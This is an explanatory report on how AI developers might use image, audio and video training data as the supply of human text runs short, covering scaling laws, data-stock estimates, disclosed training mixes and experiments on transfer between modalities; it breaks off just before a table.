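# Why AI developers might keep scaling image, audio and video training data after text runs short

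## What happens when text data runs short?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn mainly from human-written text on the web. Developers have improved these models partly by training them on more text. The training datasets of leading models have historically more than doubled in size every year, while the supply of text grows by only a few percent a year. Developers who want to keep enlarging their datasets will eventually have to add something else, and images, audio and video are one candidate. Researchers call this multimodal data, where a modality is a kind of data such as text or sound. How much the shortage leads developers to use it depends on how much text is left and how much they need.

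### Why bigger models need more text

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about 0.8 English words each. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token trillions of times. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more likely. Loss is the average prediction error, so lower is better.

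Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and a formula that describes the fall is a scaling law. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, give the standard version, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 and which people call the Chinchilla law after the model in that work:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other symbols are constants that researchers fit to experiments, including E, the loss that scaling cannot remove. The N term is the added loss from a model that is too small, and the D term is the added loss from too little data. Enlarging the model without adding data shrinks only the N term.

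Both kinds of growth cost compute. Training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so the total is C = 6ND. For a fixed C, a developer can choose a large model that sees little text or a small one that sees a lot. The split that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal, and Hoffmann and colleagues put it at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Replacing N with D/20 gives C = 6D²/20, and therefore:

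D = √(20C/6)

The square root appears because the model and dataset grow together, so a hundred times more compute trains a model ten times larger on a dataset ten times larger. For a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 20C/6 is about 1.7 × 10²⁹. Its square root is about 4.1 × 10¹⁴, or roughly 400 trillion tokens, for a model of some 20 trillion parameters. In a 2024 study of whether AI scaling could continue through 2030, the research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4's training used around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for which the same formula gives about 8 trillion tokens.

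### When the text might run out

The best-known forecast comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, also published by Epoch AI. They based their estimate of the text supply on Google's search index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives around 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, their median estimate was 510 trillion.

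They then made two corrections. The first lowers the estimate because a lot of web text is poor. Filtering experiments suggested that, after removing duplicates, developers could use only 10% to 40% of it without much harm to performance. The second raises the estimate because a model can train on the same text several times, and the forecast lets repetition multiply the stock by up to five. The corrections partly offset each other, leaving an "effective" stock of about 300 trillion tokens of public human text, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

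The demand estimate is the average of two projections. One extended the historical growth of language-model datasets, about 2.4 times a year. The other applied the square-root formula to a projection of training compute. Demand reaches supply in 2028 at the median, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The training run at that point is the 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP run above, whose 400 trillion tokens are close to the estimated stock, given the wide interval around that estimate.

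All of this assumes compute-optimal training, but many developers deliberately depart from it. Smaller models cost less to run, so a company that expects heavy use may "overtrain" a smaller model, using more text than is compute-optimal and accepting slightly worse performance for the same training compute. Overtraining fivefold means using 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20, which takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much data at the same compute. In the forecast, this moves full use of the text stock from 2028 to 2027. Overtraining a hundredfold would have moved it to 2025. Meta overtrained Llama 3 70B, a current model at the time of the forecast, about tenfold.

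In 2022 the same group expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024, but two findings have since pushed that date back. Carefully filtered web pages train models at least as well as books and papers do, which raised the estimated stock of high-quality text about fivefold. Repeating data also does less harm than the group had assumed, which raised the estimate by a further two to five times. Another finding of that size could move the date again.

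### What has changed since the forecast

*AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, gave estimates similar to earlier ones. It estimated that datasets were growing by a factor of 2.7 a year, that the stock of public human text was between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens, and that training runs could use all of it before 2030. It also suggested that demand for human text might slow because developers were shifting compute towards reasoning training, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers and produces most of its own training material. Epoch AI estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 started its reasoning training with tens of millions of tokens of human-made data and generated trillions.

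The dataset sizes that developers still publish have grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. The largest known dataset in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens. At the forecast's rate of 2.4 times a year, that would have become about 86 trillion over two years. In 2026 DeepSeek reported more than 32 trillion for both of its V4 models, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* put the larger one, V4-Pro, at 33 trillion. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining.

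Thirty-three trillion tokens is about a ninth of the estimated effective stock. If datasets grew 2.4 times a year, they would reach the full stock in two and a half years. At the slower growth rate in the published figures, they would take five to six years, and the date would still fall near the end of the forecast's range. Nothing in these disclosures matches the scenario in which hundredfold overtraining uses up the stock by 2025.

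They may not describe the leading developers, though. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes for several of their most compute-intensive models. It is also hard to say how far the newest models depart from the compute-optimal ratio. V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, in this case 49 billion of 1.6 trillion. It was trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter, but only about 20 per total parameter. The rule of 20 came from models that use every parameter on every token, and researchers understand the scaling of mixture-of-experts models less well.

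According to the same Stanford report, leading AI researchers have publicly declared that the pool of high-quality human text is already exhausted, a condition some call "peak data". This can be true even though the estimated stock of 300 trillion is nine times larger than a current dataset, because that figure includes repeated passes and a great deal of ordinary web text. A developer can run out of new books, papers and good code long before it has used every acceptable web page. New web pages are also becoming less useful as a source of human writing. Stanford HAI cites research by the firm Graphite finding that since January 2025 more than half of newly published online content has been AI-generated.

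### What "running short" means

Text remains available after a developer has used it, so "running short" means that the supply of text grows more slowly than training demand. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that web data grows by 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Epoch AI's 2024 study puts the stock's growth at about 7% a year. Both rates are far too low to keep up, because under the square-root formula a fourfold increase in compute calls for twice the data.

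Progress can continue in the meantime. The responses open to developers, apart from inventing methods that learn more from each token, are these:

- They can repeat text, which costs almost nothing in quality for up to about four passes and then pays off less and less, according to the 2023 experiments that *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises.
- They can enlarge the model while the dataset stays the same size.
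- They can train on synthetic data, meaning text that AI models have written, although Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that it can fully make up for a lack of real text in pretraining.
- They can seek private data such as messages and closed social media posts, which would delay the shortage by about a year and a half on Villalobos and colleagues' estimate and would raise serious privacy and legal problems.
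- They can add other modalities, as the developer of Kimi K2.5 did by pretraining on about 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens, according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026).

Repeating text during training helps less than its place on this list suggests. The estimate of 300 trillion already counts repetition, so a developer that makes several passes over the web gains no text beyond the forecast.

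Under the scaling law, enlarging the model can reduce loss only so far, because with D fixed, the data penalty B/D^β stays the same however large N becomes. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that a developer stuck at 300 trillion tokens could still gain the equivalent of up to a hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training before progress levelled off. That may be optimistic. The Chinchilla law adds its two penalties separately, which implies that a shortage of data raises the loss of small and large models equally. But when Xu and colleagues trained models repeatedly on small fixed datasets, having less data raised the loss more in larger models. Their models had between 72 million and 1.4 billion parameters and saw at most 400 million unique tokens, so it is unknown whether the effect is as strong in the largest models.

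Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to get past the shortage because money and effort would move to data once it became the scarce input. They named other modalities as one of three likely routes, along with synthetic data and better data efficiency.

### Two arguments for images, audio and video

Epoch AI made a stronger prediction in 2024, arguing that audiovisual modelling would be "valuable enough on its own" for developers to scale it up. A model with good vision could organise information inside an office workflow or operate a web browser. Fluent and fast speech would improve voice assistants, live translation and customer service. A text shortage adds to the incentive, because developers lose less by using compute on images when that compute can no longer do much with new text. These incentives would exist even if training on images didn't make a model better at language.

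In the same study, Epoch AI separately suggested, with much less confidence, that training on several modalities might improve language ability through transfer, where training on one modality or task improves performance on another. It cited experiments in which models trained on speech and text together did better than models trained on either alone. But it said research on transfer between modalities was scarce and declined to conclude that the benefit was real. More simply, developers can transcribe speech and train on the resulting text.

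So there are two claims, and they need different evidence:

- **The replacement claim** is that multimodal data can do the work of the missing text, so that a model which has run out of new writing keeps improving at language and reasoning by training on images, audio and video.
- **The stand-alone claim** is that the ability to see, hear, and generate or act on images and sound is worth paying for whatever happens to language ability.

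The claim that image, audio and video data can replace text depends on how well learning transfers between them, which experiments can test, and on how much of the data exists. Epoch AI's publications disagree about whether there is enough. Villalobos and colleagues judged the stocks of images and video too small to prevent a bottleneck, while the study of scaling through 2030 found that they might allow training runs ten times larger than text alone would. The claim that the data is worth using for its own sake depends on what customers and researchers would do with the resulting abilities, and on what the data costs.

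A developer could accept the stand-alone claim and still buy far less data than it would need to make up for the text shortage. Epoch AI noted that images made up 10% to 40% of the datasets used to train multimodal models in 2024, and that other modalities would have to far outweigh text to expand the total supply by much. *AI in 2030* forecast that developers would scale up multimodal data significantly in the near term, but described further scaling as uncertain. If only the stand-alone claim holds, a developer has reason to stop once another trillion tokens of video no longer improves a product enough to justify the cost, even if hundreds of trillions remain unused.

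## How much image, audio and video data exists, and how much is used?

Epoch AI researchers have made two estimates of the stock of images and online video. One puts it at the equivalent of about 440 trillion text tokens and the other at about 1,650 trillion, compared with roughly 500 trillion tokens of raw text on the indexed web. Both depend on a guess about how many text tokens an image is worth, and the candidate values differ by a factor of more than 300. The developers that publish figures have used less than 4% of online video, and mostly far less.

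### How pictures and sound become tokens

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, so a developer first has to convert each image into tokens. Software divides the image into a grid of small squares called patches, and a separate neural network, called an encoder, turns each patch into a token. *Emu3.5* (2025) describes a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in which each token covers 16 by 16 pixels. An image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens, and one of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 4,096. Each token is an entry in a fixed list of 131,072 visual codes, much as a text token is an entry in a vocabulary.

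Video is a series of images, and the developer decides how many to keep. The Emu3.5 team kept an average of 0.27 frames a second, or about one every four seconds. At 1,024 tokens a frame, that is about 280 tokens per second of footage. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an encoder that averages each group of four consecutive frames, which cuts the number of tokens to a quarter. Audio needs far fewer tokens than video. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the encoder in Alibaba's model produces one token for every 160 milliseconds of audio, or 6.25 a second.

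These token counts determine how much computation training takes, because a model does about as much work on a visual token as on a text token. But they are a poor guide to how much a model can learn from the data. For example, Emu3.5's encoder produces as many tokens from a photograph of a blank wall as from a same-sized photograph of a newspaper page. To compare stocks of data, researchers instead use text-token equivalents, an estimate of how many text tokens an image or a second of video is worth.

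In 2024, Epoch AI gathered several possible figures for how much text an image is worth. The low figure comes from Henighan and colleagues, who estimated in 2020 that an image adds as much information to its description as two or three words would, although their images measured only 32 by 32 pixels. The high figure comes from Chameleon-34B, a 2024 Meta model that uses 1,024 tokens for an image of 512 by 512 pixels. OpenAI's pricing gives a figure between the two, since in June 2024 it charged GPT-4o users for 255 tokens for an image of that size.

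Epoch AI also derived rates for converting images to text tokens from the size of image codes. A token from a list of 2¹¹ codes can carry at most 11 bits, and a text token from a typical vocabulary of 2¹⁶ entries can carry at most 16. One encoder represents a 256 by 256 image with 32 tokens of 11 bits, so the image is equivalent to 32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens. Another uses 256 tokens of 18 bits, which gives about 290 text tokens. The method assumes that a bit of image data is as useful for training as a bit of text, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

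The choice of rate decides whether the world's images are a footnote to the text stock or many times larger than it. Here is what 10 trillion images, a common estimate of the total, would be worth at each rate:

| Text tokens per image | Origin of the rate | Value of 10 trillion images, in text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Information in a 32 by 32 image | 30 trillion |
| 22 | Compact code for a 256 by 256 image | 220 trillion |
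| 290 | More detailed image code | 2,900 trillion |
| 1,024 | Chameleon's code for a 512 by 512 image | about 10,000 trillion |

Text tokens vary in size too, but much less. Motif 3 was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, which would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers that *Motif 3* (2026) compares.

### Two estimates of the stock

In an appendix to their forecast of when text will run out, Villalobos and colleagues counted each image as 30 tokens. This is the geometric mean of 3 and 300, where 300 represents the several hundred tokens that image encoders often use. They estimated the stock of images at 300 trillion text-token equivalents, which corresponds to people taking 1 trillion pictures a year for ten years.

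For video they started from YouTube and treated each second as one image. The calculation has four steps:

1. Users upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, which is about 1 trillion seconds a year.
2. Ten years at that rate gives about 10 trillion seconds.
3. At 30 tokens a second, YouTube holds about 300 trillion text-token equivalents.
4. YouTube accounts for 7% of internet traffic. If it also holds 7% of all online video, the total is 300 trillion divided by 0.07, or a little over 4,000 trillion.

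The published figures are lower, at 100 trillion tokens for YouTube and 1,350 trillion for all online video. These correspond to 10 tokens a second, so the paper's arithmetic doesn't match its stated assumption of 30. At 30 tokens a second, online video would be worth about eight times the 510 trillion tokens of raw web text, rather than less than three times as the published figure implies.

Correcting the threefold error in the value of video makes the data last only eleven months longer. The published figures for images and video, added to web text, make the total stock about four times larger. With datasets growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, developers would use up the addition in about a year and eight months. The corrected figures make the stock nine and a half times larger, and the addition would last about two years and seven months. Both estimates assume that images and video survive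 filtering as well as text does, and that a text-token equivalent can replace a token of text.

Step 4 is the weakest part of the calculation because traffic measures how much video people watch, not how much exists. A film streamed by a million people counts a million times in traffic but only once in the stock. In its 2024 study of scaling through 2030, Epoch AI used the same 7% to argue nearly the opposite, that the internet probably doesn't hold much more video than YouTube. It multiplied an estimated 14 billion YouTube videos by their average length of 615 seconds to get 8.6 trillion seconds, then rounded up to 10 trillion for the whole internet. The two estimates agree closely about YouTube, but their totals for all online video differ about fourteenfold.

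Epoch AI converted 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video at 22 text tokens per image or second. This gives 220 trillion text-token equivalents for each, or roughly 400 trillion in total. It then added audio that doesn't duplicate a video's soundtrack or an existing transcript. It estimated that there are between 500 billion and 1 trillion seconds of this audio in public, including about 350 billion seconds of podcasts and 24 billion seconds of songs on Spotify. Software can store good-quality sound in under 1,500 bits a second, or just under 100 text tokens of 16 bits each, so the audio adds another 50 to 100 trillion text-token equivalents.

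That audio figure seems high. Qwen3.5-Omni uses 6.25 tokens per second of audio, and at that rate the same recordings would come to only 3 to 6 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI concluded that multimodal data might plausibly triple the data available for training, but its central figures imply only about a doubling. They are 500 trillion tokens of text, 440 trillion of images and video, and at most 100 trillion of audio, for a total of about 1,000 trillion. Under the square-root formula, tripling the data allows a training run nine times larger, close to the tenfold increase Epoch AI describes, while doubling it allows one four times larger.

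These central figures are very uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that an image or a second of video is worth 2 to 290 tokens, which it called "an extremely rough guess". Its estimate for 2030, adjusted for filtering and repetition, ranges from 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens. For the upper figure, it assumed 2,000 trillion tokens of text plus 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each, for a total of 6,000 trillion. It then assumed that this stock doubles by 2030, that filters remove 80% of it, and that models train on the rest ten times.

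### Why the estimates led to different conclusions

Villalobos and colleagues found more image and video data than Epoch AI did, but unlike Epoch AI, they concluded that it would not prevent a bottleneck, because the two studies addressed different questions. Villalobos and colleagues considered whether the extra data would let datasets keep growing at the historical rate. Exponential growth uses up almost any fixed stock quickly, and at that rate, tripling the data allows only 15 more months of growth.

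In a later study, Epoch AI estimated that electricity, chip supply and data would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. Web text alone would support about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so data would be the tightest limit if developers had only text. Doubling the data would raise that limit to about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, making power the tighter constraint. If multimodal data can substitute for text at all, it could therefore remove the data limit for this decade, but might not remove it permanently.

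An older forecast gave images much longer. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, expected developers to exhaust vision data between 2030 and 2060, and described their estimates of the stock as lower bounds. They projected demand from the datasets of vision models, which were smaller than those of language models and grew separately. But Epoch AI found from its records of training compute that standalone vision models never caught up with language models after 2020, and that the largest models became multimodal instead. If language models are the main users of image data, they could exhaust it sooner than the 2022 projection implied.

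### How much text is hidden in speech

Transcribing the speech in videos yields ordinary text, so there is no need to estimate how much text the video data is equivalent to. People speak at about 100 to 160 words a minute. At 0.8 words per token, that is 2.1 to 3.3 tokens a second, so 10 trillion seconds of video would hold 21 to 33 trillion tokens.

This is an upper limit, since it assumes somebody is talking in every second of every video. Music makes up 13% of the 80 million web videos described in *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina et al., 2026), and the Emu3.5 team found so many silent videos in its collection that it had to reduce their share. Some of the rest duplicates text already on the web, such as scripts, lyrics and published speeches. Podcasts add only about a trillion tokens.

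The upper limit is about the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro's whole pretraining dataset, so a developer could notice the difference. It would add 4% to 6% to the 510 trillion tokens of web text, or about a year's growth in the text stock. Private speech might add a similar amount. Epoch AI estimated that WhatsApp users alone record 1 trillion to 10 trillion seconds of voice messages over ten years, but these raise the same privacy problems as written messages.

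The calculation also gives a minimum value for video. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the useful information in a video might be overwhelmingly in the spoken words. In that case, a second of video would be worth 2 or 3 text tokens instead of 22 or 30, and all the video on the internet would add tens of trillions of tokens rather than the estimated hundreds or thousands of trillions. Most of the estimated stock would therefore help a developer improve language ability only if the pictures teach a model something that the soundtrack doesn't.

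### How much of it is worth training on

Both estimates count a second of video as equal to a separate photograph, which probably overvalues video. Successive frames are mostly alike, and video compression exploits this. By Epoch AI's figures, a typical high-resolution image is 2 megabytes and an hour of high-definition video is about 1 gigabyte, so a second of video takes up less than a sixth of the space of a single image.

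Single images also contain a lot of repetition. *How Many Visual Tokens Do Multimodal Language Models Need?* (2026) tested methods that discard the less informative visual tokens before the model answers a question. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B kept about 98% of its average score on a set of vision tests with 60% of the tokens left. The experiment used a model that was already trained, so it doesn't show that a developer could discard the same 40% during training. But it suggests that the number of tokens an encoder produces overstates how much information the image contains.

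The figure of 10 trillion images has a different weakness, because it counts the pictures people take, many of which never leave a phone. The largest collections that developers have described are much smaller. Xu and Li, in *Multimodal Data Foundation at Industry Scale*, describe a pipeline at Meta that processes more than 100 billion images with accompanying text, or about 1% of the 10 trillion. They also report that a filter for English captions had been discarding over half of the available pairs. A developer that drops such a filter can double its data without collecting new images.

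The footage a developer discards depends on what the model is for. In the first stage of Emu3.5's training, the team removed very short and low-resolution videos. It also removed "talking-head" videos, in which a person speaks to the camera, because they offer little visual variety. For the second stage, it used AI models to score frame sharpness and transcript quality, and to remove frames that looked too similar to others. A developer collecting speech to make up for a shortage of text would want to keep the talking-head videos, because they contain a lot of speech. Epoch AI's assumption that filters remove 80% comes from experience with web text, and nobody has established a comparable figure for video.

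People could, however, produce new video far faster than new text. Villalobos and colleagues noted that manufacturers made 7 billion image sensors in 2020. If all of them recorded continuously for a year, they would produce about 2 × 10¹⁷ seconds of video, roughly 20,000 times the 10 trillion seconds in Epoch AI's estimate. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would need a year to write 70 trillion words, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

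Most of those cameras would film empty corridors or the insides of pockets, and nobody currently collects the footage. Uploaded video grows by only about 10% a year, with one trillion new seconds added to about 10 trillion. That is slightly faster than the 3% to 7% for text but far slower than the growth of training datasets. To make the supply of video grow faster than demand, a developer would have to arrange for more to be recorded.

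### What developers have disclosed

Published training mixes vary a great deal, even between models from the same company:

| Model | Pretraining tokens | What is known of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | about 40 trillion | Text and images together |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 22 trillion | Text and images together |
| Emu3.5 | about 13 trillion | About 80% from data with images or video |
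| Kimi K2.5 | about 30 trillion | 15 trillion of text, then 15 trillion of mixed text and visual data |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | about 4 trillion in its general stage | 79% images, audio and video |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 48 trillion | 26 trillion of text, then 22 trillion of multimodal data |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 30 trillion | 27 trillion of text, then 3 trillion of multimodal data |

The Chinese company Xiaomi first trained the two MiMo models on text alone, then attached encoders for images and sound and continued training on multimodal data, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). The multimodal stage accounted for 46% of the tokens for the Flash version and 10% for the Pro version. A lack of data can't explain Pro's lower share, because Xiaomi had already assembled 22 trillion tokens for Flash.

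Many of the "multimodal" tokens in these totals are text. Images come with captions, videos with transcripts, and scanned documents with the words on the page. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026), images came with an average of 21 text tokens each in caption data and 176 in data that consisted mainly of documents. The figure of 22 trillion tokens for MiMo-V2.6-Flash's second stage therefore overstates how much visual and audio data the model was trained on.

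Visual tokens may be quite a small share of the 15 trillion mixed tokens used to train Kimi K2.5. The developers compared several mixtures with the same total number of tokens, and the one with 10% visual tokens, added from the start, did best. If they used that ratio for the full model, they trained it on about 1.5 trillion visual tokens. Kimi K2.5 continued the training of Kimi K2, which had already been trained on 15 trillion text tokens, so visual tokens would make up around 5% of the combined total.

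Qwen3.5-Omni, by contrast, was trained mostly on data other than text. Of the roughly 4 trillion tokens in its general training stage, 0.92 trillion were text, 1.99 trillion audio, 0.95 trillion images and 0.43 trillion video with or without sound. This mix reflects what Alibaba built the model to do, which is to hold spoken conversations and follow audio and video. Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3.5 was also trained on interleaved text, images and video from the beginning, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), which describes a search model built on Qwen3.5.

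Emu3.5 is the clearest case of a model that learned mainly from video. Frames and transcripts from internet videos made up 55% of its training data in both training stages, and pure text made up about a fifth. Emu3.5 started from Qwen3, an existing language model, so it did not have to learn language from that text. Its training also counted errors on visual tokens half as much as errors on text tokens, so that the far more numerous visual tokens would not dominate.

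### How much of the world's video this represents

Emu3.5's video collection contained 63 million videos averaging six and a half minutes each, or about 790 years of footage. That is 25 billion seconds, or 0.25% of the estimated 10 trillion seconds. At 0.27 frames per second and 1,024 tokens per frame, it yields nearly 7 trillion tokens.

All online video would yield about 2,800 trillion tokens if it were encoded with Emu3.5's method. The largest training run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030 would process about 820 trillion, less than a third of that, so a developer using this method would run out of compute before it ran out of video. If a second of video is worth 22 text tokens, as Epoch AI guessed, then processing it as 280 visual tokens takes more than twelve times as much computation as processing the equivalent text.

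The largest open collection of video is LAION-BVD, which Hochlehnert and colleagues assembled to give academic researchers data closer to what companies have. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 1.3 billion links to videos on YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion. They tried to download 130 million of these and succeeded with about 60%. The resulting 80 million videos total 13.5 million hours, nearly 18 times as long as InternVid, previously the largest open dataset of its kind.

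| Collection | Hours | Share of 10 trillion seconds |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-BVD, clips with captions | 168,000 | 0.006% |
| InternVid | 760,000 | 0.03% |
| Emu3.5 | 6.9 million | 0.25% |
| LAION-BVD, all videos | 13.5 million | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni (audio and video) | more than 100 million | more than 3.6% |

If the remaining LAION-BVD links worked as often as those already tried and led to videos of the same average length, the full list would provide about 5% of the estimated stock. Hochlehnert and colleagues think there are enough videos and say the main bottleneck is the computing power, storage and engineering needed to download and process them. They used 2,000 virtual servers for the downloads. Video platforms can also restrict access. Captioning is another bottleneck, and the team used AI models to caption only 168,000 hours of video, just over 1% of what it had downloaded.

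The entry for Qwen3.5-Omni probably overstates Alibaba's use of video. At 6.25 tokens a second, the model's 1.99 trillion audio tokens correspond to about 88 million hours. Unless Alibaba trained the model on the same recordings many times, it must have used most of the 100 million hours as audio without video.

These figures come almost entirely from Chinese companies and academic groups. Meta has disclosed more than most large American developers, but not the breakdown of Llama 4's training data. Meta's *Llama 4* page describes pretraining on "large amounts of unlabeled text and vision tokens", without giving their proportions. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, a catalogue page for the model, lists the sources as publicly available data, licensed data and information from Meta's own services, including public Instagram and Facebook posts. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency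 Report*, the entry for the five largest public datasets behind the model is "Not disclosed", and Meta scored zero on that question.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclose even less. In 2024, Epoch AI could give the share of image data in the training mix for only one leading closed model, GPT-4, and that figure, 15%, was unconfirmed. The share was 37% for Chameleon and 17% for Qwen-VL, an early Alibaba model. Google owns YouTube, so it could be training on a much larger share of the world's video than Alibaba or the Emu3.5 team, and outsiders would have no direct way to find out.

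## Does training on images and video improve language and reasoning?

In most experiments so far, training on images and video has left a model's general language ability roughly unchanged. The exceptions are gains in specific skills. Models trained on pictures do somewhat better at written problems about space, such as following a route, and one group improved scientific reasoning by training models on page images of scientific documents.

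Training on images and video helps with a text shortage only if it makes a model better at language than training on the same text alone. Suppose a developer trains one model on 500 billion tokens of text, and another on the same text plus 500 billion tokens of video. If the second model is worse at predicting text, the video has harmed its language ability. If the two are equally good, the video has done no harm and may have taught the model to handle video, but it has not replaced any missing text. Researchers often present equal scores as a success, which they are for a developer who wants a model that can interpret images, but not for one who needs a substitute for text.

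### Competition and synergy between modalities

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, made an early attempt to measure how modalities affect each other. The team, mostly at Meta, ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech and computer code. They trained models on one kind at a time and then on pairs in equal shares, and fitted a scaling law for the pairs:

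L(i, j) = ½[L(i) + L(j)] − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

The first part is the average loss of two separate models, one for each modality. C is the most that the two modalities can help each other. The last two terms are the penalty for making them share a model, and they shrink as the number of parameters N and the total number of tokens D grow. The shared model does worse than two separate ones if the penalty is larger than C, which the team calls competition, and better if the penalty is smaller than C, which they call synergy. The "competition barrier" is the point where the penalty equals C.

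For speech and text, the formula predicted that crossing the barrier with the least compute would take a model of about 28 billion parameters trained on 45 billion tokens. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier. In 2024, Epoch AI based its tentative case for transfer on speech-and-text experiments of this kind.

This result gives less support for replacing text than it seems to. The formula averages the speech and text losses, so a large improvement on speech would count as synergy even if text prediction stayed the same or got slightly worse. Speech is also the modality most likely to help with text, because it consists of words, and the team did not run the same large test on images. The model was also far from compute-optimal. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, its 30 billion parameters would require about 600 billion tokens.

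The experiments suggest that competition is partly a problem of small models. In one run of a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the loss on speech stopped falling for roughly 15,000 training steps. Such pauses became rarer as models grew.

### Adding video and captions to a fixed amount of text

*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured text prediction separately. The researchers, at Meta and New York University, trained every model from scratch. Many multimodal projects instead start from a finished language model, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the visual data from abilities the model already had. The study's standard model uses 1.5 billion parameters on each token. It learns text in the usual way, and learns images and video frames by removing noise added during training.

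All four models in the main comparison received 520 billion tokens of web text. One received nothing else. The other three also received about 520 billion multimodal tokens, in these forms:

- raw video, with no accompanying text
- images from the web with their captions
- a mixture of video, captioned images and video labelled with actions

The team then measured the models' perplexity, a rescaled version of loss on which lower is also better, on unseen web text. The model trained with raw video did marginally better than the text-only model. The one trained with the full mixture did slightly worse, and the one trained with captioned images did worst. On an in-house collection called Notes, which resembles the training text less, all three multimodal models lost some ground relative to the text-only model. Visual training may therefore slightly worsen performance on unfamiliar kinds of writing.

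Tong and colleagues suspect that the harm came from the captions rather than the pictures, because captions are unlike ordinary web prose. They measured how far three sets of captions were from the training text, with 0 meaning identical in direction. Ordinary web captions scored 0.196, captions for stock photographs 0.215 and AI-written captions 0.286. The more distant sets harmed text prediction more. Three sets are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation also fits the good result from video that had no accompanying text.

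It matters more for a text shortage that the multimodal models processed twice as many tokens as the text-only model and ended up about equally good at text. Another 520 billion tokens of new text would have lowered the loss, as scaling laws predict, but the video provided very little of that improvement.

In smaller runs, Tong and colleagues combined 0 to 100 billion text tokens with 0 to 100 billion multimodal tokens. Adding text to a fixed amount of visual data consistently improved image generation, while adding visual data to a fixed amount of text barely changed text prediction. They think text helps because people request images in words, so a model that understands the request better draws a better picture. Models also answered questions about images better after training on 20 billion tokens of such questions plus 80 billion tokens of text, video or captioned images than after training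 on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone.

### Replacing the pictures with blanks

The most careful test of what images contribute is *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, July 2026), by a group at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. They trained models on 250 billion text tokens plus between 0 and 75 billion multimodal tokens. The average score on 16 text benchmarks was about the same however much multimodal data they added. The multimodal models did better on two kinds of puzzle that involve reading a description of a maze or a map, and their lead was wider among larger models.

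The text in the added examples could have produced the gain, even though it looked like transfer from images to text. The examples were web images with captions and documents that mix images with prose.

*More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) compared models trained on the same examples with and without the pictures. If an example is a captioned photograph of a tractor in a field, one model receives the photograph as a series of patches and then predicts the caption. A matching model receives the same number of identical, meaningless padding tokens instead of the patches and then predicts the same caption.

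Replacing the pictures with padding is a better control than removing the whole example, which would also remove the caption and change the balance of the training data and the amount of training. With padding, both models train on the same words in the same order, at the same positions and for the same number of steps. Any difference between them must come from the content of the pictures or from chance.

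The team trained a pair of models at each of six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, on up to 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion multimodal ones. They counted errors only on text tokens, and they measured the effect of the pictures as a relative gap in loss:

gap = (loss with padding − loss with images) / loss with images

Training with pictures made essentially no difference on plain text, where the gap ranged from −0.095% to +0.128% and averaged −0.006%. The balance between model size and data that gave the lowest text loss was also nearly the same with and without pictures.

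On text that accompanies images, the models with pictures did better at every level of compute, and the gap grew from about 3.6% to 8.1% as the compute spent on multimodal tokens rose 24-fold. The gap was roughly proportional to compute to the power 0.25, so it doubled with each sixteenfold increase. Larger and longer-trained models were better at using a picture to predict the words beside it. This skill is valuable in a product that reads charts or screenshots, but it doesn't help when there is no picture.

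Scores on text-only tests tell a similar story. The language column below averages 15 general benchmarks, and the spatial column averages six groups of written problems about space:

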